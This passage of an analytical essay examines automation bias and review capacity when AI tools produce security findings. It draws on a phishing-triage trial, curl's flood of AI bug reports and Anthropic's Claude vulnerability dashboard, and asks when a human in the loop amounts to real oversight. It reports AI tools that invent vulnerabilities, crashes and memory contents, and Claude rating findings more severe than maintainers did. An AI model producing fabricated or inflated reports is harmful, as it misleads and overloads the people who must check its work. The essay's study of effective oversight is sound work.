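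In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They describe complacency as a failure to monitor the machine when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and argue that it overlaps with automation bias because both depend on where people direct their attention.

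According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. But Alberdi (2009) warns that "complacency" is often too simple an explanation. How people use a machine's help also depends on the particular case, their own skill and the design of the tool.

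A reviewer may accept a wrong verdict because of bias towards the machine or because they could not recognise the error. Researchers can separate the two by using a comparison group that judges the same cases without the machine. They can also record each person's judgement before and after they see the machine's output, and count the correct judgements that wrong output overturns, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes. The paper cites a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

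### A trial with 167 security analysts

The most direct evidence from security work is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). The agent is a Microsoft product that sorts e-mails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the result.

Each of 167 outside security analysts classified 25 real e-mails as malicious or not malicious. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

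- The control group (52 people) saw the e-mails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, and received the e-mails that it had labelled malicious first.
- The "Blind" group (59) received the e-mails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

The agent had classified all 93 e-mails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. Each analyst's 25 e-mails included one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless e-mail with a false "malicious" verdict. The false verdicts came with plausible explanations. For example, a phishing e-mail imitating Microsoft 365 carried the explanation the agent had written for a harmless Microsoft 365 message.

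Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless e-mail.

| E-mail | Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | Aware group | Control group |
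|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Attack | Malicious (right) | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |

Analysts in the control group, who had no verdict to follow, missed 17% of these attacks. The Aware group's miss rate was 29 percentage points higher. Each analyst saw only one such e-mail, so these rates are based on about 26 misses among 56 people in the Aware group and 9 among 52 in the control group. The 95% interval for the difference is about 12 to 46 points, so the effect is hard to dismiss but its size is uncertain.

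False "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp these verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent about 53% more time on malicious e-mails than the control group. But the interval for the effect on errors runs from 13 points fewer to 24 points more, so the effect could still be large. Other work offers some support for a real asymmetry. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine labels a case normal, and Liu and Gao found that false assurances misled language models while false alarms did not.

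The order of the e-mails may explain part of the 29 points. After the first five e-mails, the Aware group had 20 left, only one of which was an attack. The control group saw the e-mails in random order, so about one in five was an attack throughout. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, so the Aware group might have missed more attacks even without seeing the verdicts. The Blind group's results could settle this, but Bono does not report how often that group missed these attacks.

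### When deferring is reasonable

Following a machine that is usually right will sometimes lead to a mistake, and that alone does not make it irrational. Of the 20 e-mails that each Aware analyst saw with a "not malicious" verdict, one was an attack. Suppose an analyst's own judgement was as good as the control group's, so that they suspected 83% of attacks and 35% of harmless e-mails. By Bayes' rule, an e-mail that the analyst suspected and the agent had cleared was an attack with a probability of

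(0.05 × 0.83) / (0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.35) = 11%

Under the trial's scoring, calling an e-mail malicious paid off only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. An analyst who cared only about points would therefore have accepted every "not malicious" verdict and missed every planted attack. That strategy would have earned 19 points on the 20 e-mails. The Aware group's error rates imply an average of about 18.5 points and the control group's about 15.7. (This treats all suspicions as equally strong. An analyst who found clear proof of an attack should have overruled the agent.)

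So some of the Aware group's extra misses are not evidence of poor reasoning. The scoring penalized a missed attack only four times as heavily as a false alarm, and a security team might set that ratio much higher.

### Should the agent close the "harmless" cases?

Microsoft's product already closes e-mails that the agent considers harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this:

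1. Analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong.
2. Having them check these e-mails therefore adds little protection.
3. Checking them takes a lot of time.
4. Analysts remain careful about "malicious" verdicts.
5. So the agent should close the e-mails it considers harmless and leave the rest to analysts.

The time savings are large. Bono calculates that if the agent made no errors, analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. If the agent's precision and recall were both 80% and a fifth of the e-mails were malicious, they would find 3.1 times as many.

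The second premise is the weak one. Even with the wrong verdict in front of them, analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. The first premise also holds only for people who can see the verdict, which suggests a different conclusion:

1. Analysts who could not see the verdict caught 83% of the same attacks.
2. Seeing the verdict probably caused much of the drop to 54%.
3. Analysts cannot review every e-mail that the agent clears.
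4. So the team should hide the verdict and have analysts review a random sample of the cleared e-mails.

Suppose employees report 1,000 e-mails and 120 of them are attacks, roughly the proportion in Bono's collection. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall would clear 880 e-mails, 24 of them attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates to those 880.

| Treatment of the 880 cleared e-mails | Attacks caught, of 24 | False alarms |
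|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them all | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts review them all and see the verdict | 13 | 120 |
| Analysts review them all without the verdict | 20 | 300 |

When reviewers can see the verdict, they raise about nine false alarms for each attack they catch. When it is hidden, they catch seven more attacks but raise 180 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra attack. That may be acceptable if a single attack could give someone control of the company's network, but it is probably too many for routine advertising scams. At the speeds in the trial, reviewing all 880 would take about 26 hours with the verdict and 35 without it.

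Reviewing a random sample takes much less work. If analysts reviewed 100 of the cleared e-mails without seeing the agent's verdict, they would find about 2.3 of the 2.7 attacks expected among them and raise about 34 false alarms, which someone else would have to check. Analysts who saw the verdict would find only 1.5 of the attacks, so the team would estimate the agent's misses at little more than half their true number.

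The sample would show whether closing the other 780 e-mails automatically is tolerable, although it would not catch the attacks among them. The two proposals are compatible because the agent can close the cases it classifies as harmless while analysts regularly review a random sample of them without knowing the agent's verdict. Without such a sample, a team that adopts Bono's proposal would have no good way to notice if the agent began missing more attacks.

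### Who defers, and when

The strength of automation bias varies greatly between studies. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their normal work. The studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence, and all four studies without automation bias were of this kind. (The breakdown of the positive studies adds up to ten, not nine.)

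The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers directly to security experts. The Microsoft trial is evidence in the other direction, because its participants were professionals doing a familiar kind of work. But the trial paid them partly for speed, which may have made them behave more like crowd workers.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

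In the easier trials where the AI's advice contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. When the analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the trials where they and the AI disagreed.

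Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They answered 77% correctly during practice, while the public answered 52% correctly, which is close to guessing. The samples were also taken at different times, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because it never tested what participants did when the machine gave no advice.

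The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Reviewers would therefore probably defer more if the review interface let them accept a verdict with one click but required a written justification for an objection.

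A machine's good record can also lead reviewers to defer to it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This would add to the effect of errors becoming rarer as a security tool improves.

### Deciding first

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about the case.

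*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested the idea on 199 crowd workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

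| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Identified the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Cognitive forcing helped, but people who saw a wrong suggestion were still right far less often than those who never saw it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no evidence that deciding first works better than a delay. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). It mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they liked it less than seeing the suggestion immediately.

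Later results are mixed as well. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. But Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they formed a hypothesis before seeing its recommendation. In Kahn and colleagues' study, all participants decided first, and some still switched from correct answers to wrong ones.

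Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's assessment has a practical advantage if the security team saves their first and final answers. The first answer shows what the reviewer thought independently, and any change shows how much the machine influenced them.

### Blind review

Reviewers can't defer to the machine in a blind review, because they don't see its verdict before giving their final answer, if they see it at all. Blind review produces more false alarms than open review, but it can still take less work when the aim is to accept or reject a batch.

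The 299-verdict plan rises to 554 checks in an open review, using the Aware group's 46% miss rate, but only to 360 in a blind review, using the control group's 17%. Reviewers would also raise about 77 false alarms in the open review and 125 in the blind one. If a second person checks each false alarm, the totals are about 630 checks for the open review and 485 for the blind one. These figures assume that the phishing analysts' error rates apply and that the second person is always right.

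The team can easily hide a "harmless" verdict when the reviewer can judge the original evidence, such as an e-mail or a transcript of an attack on an AI model. But a reviewer who knows that every case in the sample came from the "harmless" pile can guess the verdict. The team can prevent this by mixing in cases the machine flagged, which would also counter the effect of rarity. In the phishing example, attacks would make up about 41% of a mixture of 120 flagged and 120 cleared e-mails, compared with under 3% of the cleared e-mails alone.

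Blinding a reviewer to the machine's judgement is harder when the machine has reported a software flaw, because the report is itself a claim that the flaw exists. The team can still hide the severity rating, the machine's confidence and any label such as "confirmed". It could give the reviewer the code and the steps to reproduce the problem, then ask what the flaw allows an attacker to do. If the reviewer and the machine disagree, whoever settles the dispute should not know which of them gave which answer.

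### Explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

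A reviewer can quickly check a reported crash by running the program on the file that triggers it. A "harmless" verdict can be harder to check. If it rests on the claim that the code checks all its inputs, verifying that claim may take as long as a new search for flaws.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an explanation help. Crowd workers checked the accuracy of sentences that Google's Gemini models had written. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different combinations of an AI fact-checker's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

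Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best. It raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker was right, and did not significantly change it where the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the fact-checker was right, but significantly lowered it when the fact-checker was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit.

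In a later round with more experienced workers, evidence alone no longer improved accuracy, and showing evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made workers less accurate than they were with no help. An interface that helps a security team's new reviewers may therefore not help them a few months later.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared styles of explanation for security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background classified 65% of alerts correctly with a confidence display, 71% with a short written explanation and 78% with a description of what would have changed the AI's recommendation. Accuracy was highest, at 82%, with a confidence display and an optional written explanation. Novices tended to over-trust the written explanations.

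The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether any of the four styles was better than none. It also doesn't separate out the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the ones that matter for automation bias. Each person saw only four alerts in each style. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. The results are probably most useful as a source of ideas for a larger trial.

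More information about how a machine works does not reliably help either. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which people followed an aid's wrong advice on which way to steer 60.6% of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3% when it was less so, a difference that was not significant. Participants followed wrong advice less often than right advice (57% against 75%), so they were not accepting it blindly.

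The most promising design for security reviews is to withhold the machine's conclusion and show the reviewer evidence they can test. The machine still selects that evidence, however. If it omits the one request that would expose a flaw, a reviewer who looks only at the selected material will miss the flaw too.

### Accountability

Making reviewers answerable for their decisions might encourage more careful checking, but these trials provide little evidence either way. The Microsoft trial paid analysts more for accuracy and gave extra points for recognising attacks, yet analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict still missed nearly half of the attacks. Nobody tested the same analysts without the bonus, so the bonus may have helped somewhat.

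The effect probably depends on what reviewers are accountable for. If managers count only closed cases, accepting the machine's verdict is the easiest way to meet the target. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before approving an action, but did not test whether this improves decisions. Such a record shows only that someone opened an explanation. A note of what the reviewer tested, and what result would have changed their mind, would be better evidence that they checked it.

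### AI critics

A second AI system could argue against the first one's verdict, giving the reviewer a reason to doubt it. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version by showing workers one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided the over-reliance caused by a single argument, but did not improve accuracy even when the fact-checker's verdict was right. The researchers suggest that workers may have ignored both arguments.

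Earlier experiments with AI critics had mixed results too. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in AI output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. Jain and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that debate between AI systems helps only when the debaters know something that the human judge does not.

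In security, a model often has information the reviewer lacks, since it may have read a whole program and the reviewer only a few files. A model acting as a critic could then point to the function that makes a supposedly harmless flaw reachable. But a critic that always argues against the verdict will usually be wrong if the verdicts are usually right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the critic persuades reviewers to object to 80% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. The reviewers would raise 8 justified objections and 99 unjustified ones.

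A critic is likely to be more useful if it must give the reviewer something to test, such as an input that triggers the flaw, and reports nothing when it can't. The reviewer could then run the test instead of deciding which of two fluent arguments to believe. But reviewers should not treat the lack of a report as evidence that the verdict is right, or they may start deferring to the critic.

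## When findings arrive faster than people can check them

Hiding the machine's verdict, reproducing findings and adding second reviewers all take time, and many teams already receive more findings than they can check. A team's review capacity is the number of findings it can check in a given period:

capacity = people × hours each person has / hours per finding

One reviewer who has 40 hours a week and needs 4 hours per finding can check 10 findings a week.

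### Waiting times near full capacity

Load is the number of arriving findings divided by the number the team can check in the same period. Waits become long well before the load reaches 100%. Suppose that *a* findings arrive per hour, at random moments, and that a single reviewer needs *h* hours for each on average, so the load is *a* × *h*. The average time *T* from a finding's arrival to its verdict follows in three steps:

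1. A new finding joins *Q* unfinished ones on average. The reviewer has to finish those and then the new one, so *T* = (*Q* + 1) × *h*.
2. During those *T* hours, *a* × *T* other findings arrive behind it. They are the unfinished ones when it leaves, so on average *Q* = *a* × *T*.
3. Combining the two equations gives *T* = *h* / (1 − load).

The first step assumes that review times vary so much that even a half-finished review has *h* hours left on average. Subtracting the review itself leaves the wait before anyone starts:

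wait = *h* × load / (1 − load)

For the reviewer who can check 10 findings a week, this gives the following waits.

| Findings arriving per week | Load | Average wait, in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 4 |
| 8 | 80% | 16 |
| 9 | 90% | 36 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 76 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 396 (about ten weeks) |
| 12 | 120% | grows without limit |

The waits arise because a reviewer can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. The waits would be half as long if every finding took exactly four hours, and they are longer if a few findings take days. They also grow when findings arrive in bulk. The 45 reports that curl received in one e-mail would have taken this reviewer four and a half weeks.

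When more findings arrive each week than reviewers can check, the backlog grows by the difference. Raising capacity slightly above the arrival rate stops the growth but clears the backlog very slowly. If 100 findings are waiting, 9 more arrive each week and the reviewer checks 10, catching up takes 100 weeks.

The counts on Anthropic's dashboard, given earlier, show both situations.

| Period in 2026 | New candidates per day | Reviews per day | Unreviewed at the end |
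|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May to 26 August | 33 | 32 | 21,145 |
| 26 August to 2 November | 174 | 20 | 31,590 |

Over the summer the outside firms reviewed candidates almost as fast as they arrived, and the backlog grew by only 26. Then candidates began arriving about five times as fast, while the firms reviewed fewer per day. (Anthropic updates its counts in batches, so the change may have been less sudden than it appears.) At their autumn review rate, the firms would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found no more candidates.

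### Checking everything or checking 400

Checking the 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take 126,360 hours at an assumed 4 hours each, or about 70 person-years of 1,800 hours. Checking a random sample of 400 would take 1,600 hours, which is under one person-year.

The estimate of 70 person-years depends heavily on the assumption that each finding takes 4 hours to check. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer at the software company spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical bug report. At that speed, checking the whole list would take 9 to 18 person-years, and at a full day per finding it would take 140.

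If reviewers confirmed 90% of the sample, the estimate for the whole list would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But they would not know which of the other 31,190 unscreened candidates were real (around 28,000) and which were false (around 3,100). If 1% of all the candidates were critical flaws, the sample would contain about four of them, and about 312 would remain unchecked. A team could still use the sample to decide how much of the full check is worth paying for.

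### How curl's overload changed

Curl went through two kinds of overload in about a year. In the first, many reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which the faulty function, the crash, the debugging session and the memory contents were all invented. Before curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, only one report in 20 to 30 was accurate, down from one in six, according to The New Stack's *cURL's Daniel Stenberg*.

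Curl shut down its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after trying milder remedies, which LWN describes. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Curl also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat.

Reports of invented vulnerabilities then largely stopped, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving in the spring at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. If one in 20 to 30 reports had been accurate before, doubling the volume at this accuracy would mean roughly six to nine times as many real vulnerabilities to handle.

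A real vulnerability takes much more work than an obvious fake. Someone has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug appeared, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. In his October slides, Stenberg put the work at "Hours to days per issue" and added that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix is usually quick.

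Most of the difficulty is now in deciding what a bug means for security. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that the reports are typically accurate and often include a good way to reproduce the problem, but that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity. In an early example, curl accepted one of the five "confirmed" findings from the Mythos scan. Three were false positives that described shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives among them.

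Whether a report takes hours or days to check matters a great deal to a team this small. Stenberg lists seven members of curl's security team and typically works 50 hours a week on the project himself. Eight reports a week would take up 64% of those hours at 4 hours each, or 128% at 8 hours each. He wrote before midsummer that the reports were occupying almost all his days and that a list of possible security problems outside his control took "a mental toll". He also wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

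Producing findings costs far less than checking them. The October slides cite an example from Contrast, the security vendor, in which an AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, not including the cost of fixing anything.

### What organisations do with the excess

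Most figures on overload come from surveys by companies that sell a remedy for it. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* reports on a survey by Prophet Security, whose chief executive recommends using AI to investigate every alert. Respondents estimated that their teams ignore nearly a third of alerts and that many of those later become incidents. People remember an ignored alert that led to a break-in better than the thousands that led to nothing, so the estimate of how many became incidents is probably less reliable than the estimate of how many were ignored.

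In the same survey, 72% of the teams already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. Cutting the time per alert by a quarter raises capacity by a third, so a team that had been investigating two-thirds of its alerts could investigate eight-ninths of them if the number of alerts stayed the same.

False alarms also change how developers treat findings. In a survey by Aikido, another security vendor, two-thirds of respondents said they bypass security, dismiss findings or delay fixes. Aikido also estimates that engineers lose 15% of their time to triaging alerts. If developers dismiss findings without checking them, the number of open cases falls and the team may appear to be keeping up.

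Security teams can keep up with checking findings and still be unable to fix vulnerabilities fast enough. Help Net Security describes a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders by the supply-chain company Echo. In it, 37% said the biggest barrier to better supply-chain security was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix, and 11% said their next investment would be in more detection. Even if Echo had chosen respondents at random, a sample this small would give the 37% figure a margin of error of about 11 points.

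The largest of these surveys, conducted by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, covered 902 IT and security professionals. The Alliance's announcement of the survey quotes the chief executive of Miggo Security, a vendor. Help Net Security's *Known vulnerabilities behind most application security incidents* reports that eight in ten organisations had suffered an incident in the past year tied to a vulnerability their team had already recorded. The result shows that recording a flaw gives little protection by itself, but not whether the teams had failed to check the flaw or had confirmed it and not yet fixed it.

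### Filtering, ranking, proof and limits

Teams that can't check everything have five main options, each of which introduces a different error.

| Response | Error it introduces | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a machine | Discards some real flaws | Users of the software, and people whose valid reports fail |
| Rank by risk | Never reaches flaws rated too low | Users of the software |
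| Require a working proof | Turns away real flaws that are hard to demonstrate | Reporters, who do more work, and users |
| Cap submissions | Leaves known flaws unreported | Users of the software |
| Drop the human check | Passes on false and trivial findings | Maintainers |

Elastic built a filter after its bug bounty received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An AI agent analyses each report for about $2, and a second agent challenges the analysis. If the claim looks plausible, the system tries to reproduce it. The first agent's conclusions matched those of Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Elastic had repeatedly adjusted the agent's rules using its archive of about 3,300 reports, so if the 764 came from the same archive, the agent may do worse on new ones.

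The 85% also doesn't show how many real flaws the agent would have rejected. Elastic's analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing, so an agent could agree with them often and still miss many valid reports. When Elastic ran the agent over its whole archive, it was too sceptical of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another person's browser. A person at Elastic still makes the final decision on each report, but that protects against such mistakes only if they check the agent's recommendation instead of simply accepting it. The agent saves less time when they check more carefully.

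Ranking findings doesn't let a reviewer check more of them, but it changes which ones wait. Suppose a reviewer receives 12 findings a week, 4 of them rated high, and can check 10. If the reviewer starts with those 4, they wait only briefly, but there is time for only 6 of the other 8. The backlog still grows by 2 a week, all of them rated lower, and a serious flaw with a low rating may wait indefinitely.

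Inflated ratings remove most of the benefit of ranking. Garrity found that Claude rated far more findings in Anthropic's ledger high or critical than maintainers did. If the 12 findings had Claude's mix of ratings, about 11 would go to the front, more than the reviewer can check, compared with about 6 under the maintainers' mix. Ranking therefore works best when the rating comes from someone who knows how people use the software, but getting that rating takes some of the time that ranking was meant to save.

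Requiring a working proof moves labour from the reviewer to the reporter. When the Cloud Security Alliance survey asked what would most speed up fixing, respondents most often chose clear proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw in a running system. But the requirement no longer limits the volume of reports as it once did. Stenberg notes that producing a proof used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". A proof can also show that a bug is real without showing that it is a vulnerability. Most of the 45 reports sent to curl in November described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Like XBOW's validators, a strict proof requirement also excludes real flaws that are hard to demonstrate automatically, such as missing permission checks.

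A project can limit the number of reports it receives by setting a quota, charging a fee or removing a reward. Readers of Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* suggested charging new reporters a small sum and returning it if the report proved valid. This would discourage careless reports, but also some good ones from people who can't pay or don't trust the project to judge fairly.

The finder can also hold reports back. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, according to Anthropic's May update. In its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. Holding reports back protects maintainers but leaves the flaws in the software. By May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed vulnerabilities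 rated high or critical. Anyone with a similar tool could find the same flaws in the meantime, as has already happened with some of Anthropic's earlier findings.

Deadlines limit how long a report can wait once a maintainer has it. For vulnerabilities reported from January 2027, Anthropic will aim to share details publicly after 30 days if the rating is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, unless a patch comes sooner. The earlier deadline was 90 days. In the queue above, the share of findings still unfinished after *t* working hours is

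*e*^(−(1 − load) × *t* / *h*)

If a maintainer takes findings in order of arrival, spends 4 hours on each, and receives enough to fill 95% of the time available for them, about 12% would still be unfinished after 30 days and about 0.2% after 90. It would help to handle serious findings first or ask for a 14-day extension. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline by default, which gives maintainers more time but can leave users unknowingly exposed for longer.

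Adding people avoids all five errors. Side Channels' *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* quotes one maintainer whose project had to bring in more maintainers because most of the reports were now correct. It also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, who says the kernel's much larger team can handle the increase. Curl does not have those extra people, and Stenberg would like companies that depend on it to pay for more developers, but he does not expect much to change.

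### Anthropic's direct reports

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were manually validating every bug report before Anthropic sent it out. They said Anthropic might eventually have to relax this requirement, and promised to announce any such change publicly beforehand.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's May dashboard listed 1,596 reported findings, of which 1,129, or 71%, had bypassed the outside firms and gone directly to maintainers. Anthropic called these "unvetted" and said it sent them directly because the maintainers had asked it to. Such requests can make sense, because maintainers know their own software and may not want to wait for an outsider to check a report they will have to check again anyway. Granting them arguably does not relax the general rule, since the maintainers who do the extra work have agreed to it.

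Maintainers' requests no longer account for all the direct reports. According to the May version of the dashboard, direct disclosure "happens when maintainers specifically request" untriaged findings. According to the November version, Anthropic discloses other vulnerabilities directly, without the same independent check, and this "also happens" on request. The label on the count no longer includes the words "at their request", but it still includes the warning about false positives.

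| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported after an outside firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Direct share | 71% | 63% |

The share of direct reports fell, but their number nearly tripled, even after Anthropic removed duplicates from its totals. Anthropic does not say how many of the 3,225 a maintainer had asked for. Neither the May update nor the November dashboard mentions an earlier announcement that Anthropic would relax its review. According to the current policy, every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with these counts unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of the direct reports. On this evidence, Anthropic disclosed the practice, but there is no sign that it gave the advance notice it had promised.

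Findings also piled up after outside review. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings the firms had reviewed. Duplicates explain some of the difference, and Anthropic says limited capacity is holding up many confirmed bugs. Skipping the outside check saves the firms' time, but maintainers still have to understand each report and write a fix. They had patched about one in eight of the reported findings.

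If the reports sent directly to maintainers were valid as often as the ones the firms reviewed, about 190 of the 3,225 would be false. Working out which real bugs are vulnerabilities could take maintainers much longer than dealing with the false reports. At 4 hours each, the 3,225 reports would take about seven person-years. Maintainers would have had to do some of that work anyway, but an outside review could have removed the false reports and corrected some severity ratings first.

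Anthropic could estimate how many errors reach maintainers when reports skip review by having the firms check a random sample of 400 direct reports. If it published the results by severity, maintainers could decide whether they wanted unreviewed findings.

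## When a human in the loop counts as oversight

A team that can't check every finding may still want to say that people oversee its security tool. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what it does or what follows from it. Three quite different arrangements fit that description:

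- Under approval, nothing happens to a result until a person accepts it. Elastic handles bug reports this way, since a person makes the final decision on each one.
- Under supervision, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. For example, a tester might follow an autonomous penetration test and stop it if it starts to damage a live system.
- Under an audit, the machine produces its results without interruption, and a person later checks a sample of them.

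"Human in the loop" can refer to approval, supervision or an audit. Approval fails when there are too many results to review, supervision fails when nothing happens for hours, and an audit fails when the damage is done before anyone draws the sample. Readers can therefore learn little from the phrase alone about how a system is protected.

### The argument from a person's presence

The usual argument that a system is under human oversight goes like this:

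1. A person reviews the system's output.
2. That person can detect its errors.
3. That person can act on the errors they detect.
4. So the system is overseen.

The share of errors a review stops is the product of the rates at which the three premises hold. If a reviewer properly examines 60% of the findings, recognises 70% of the errors in those, and sees 80% of their objections take effect, the review stops 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the errors. If any of the three rates is zero, it stops none. The argument also has a gap, because someone who can detect errors and act on them may not do so.

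A reviewer who has 40 seconds per finding can get through 720 in an eight-hour day. A senior engineer at Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical bug report. The 40-second check is human review only in the weak sense that a person has seen the output. At that speed, the reviewer can detect only errors that are visible on the page. They might notice that an AI model's supposedly harmful answer is really a refusal, but they can't set up a program and test it. If the tool replayed a reported crash for them, 40 seconds might be enough to confirm it, but not to work out whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

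Another reviewer has plenty of time but can't reproduce the exploit, perhaps because it needs a medical device that the team doesn't own. The finding may be false, or the reviewer may have made a mistake. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk, so it matters a lot what the reviewer may do when unsure. If the form offers only "valid" and "invalid", they have to guess. The review still protects people if the form also offers "unresolved" and nobody acts on unresolved findings until someone else has looked at them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) includes "undecided" among the verdicts in its framework for checking AI-produced research.

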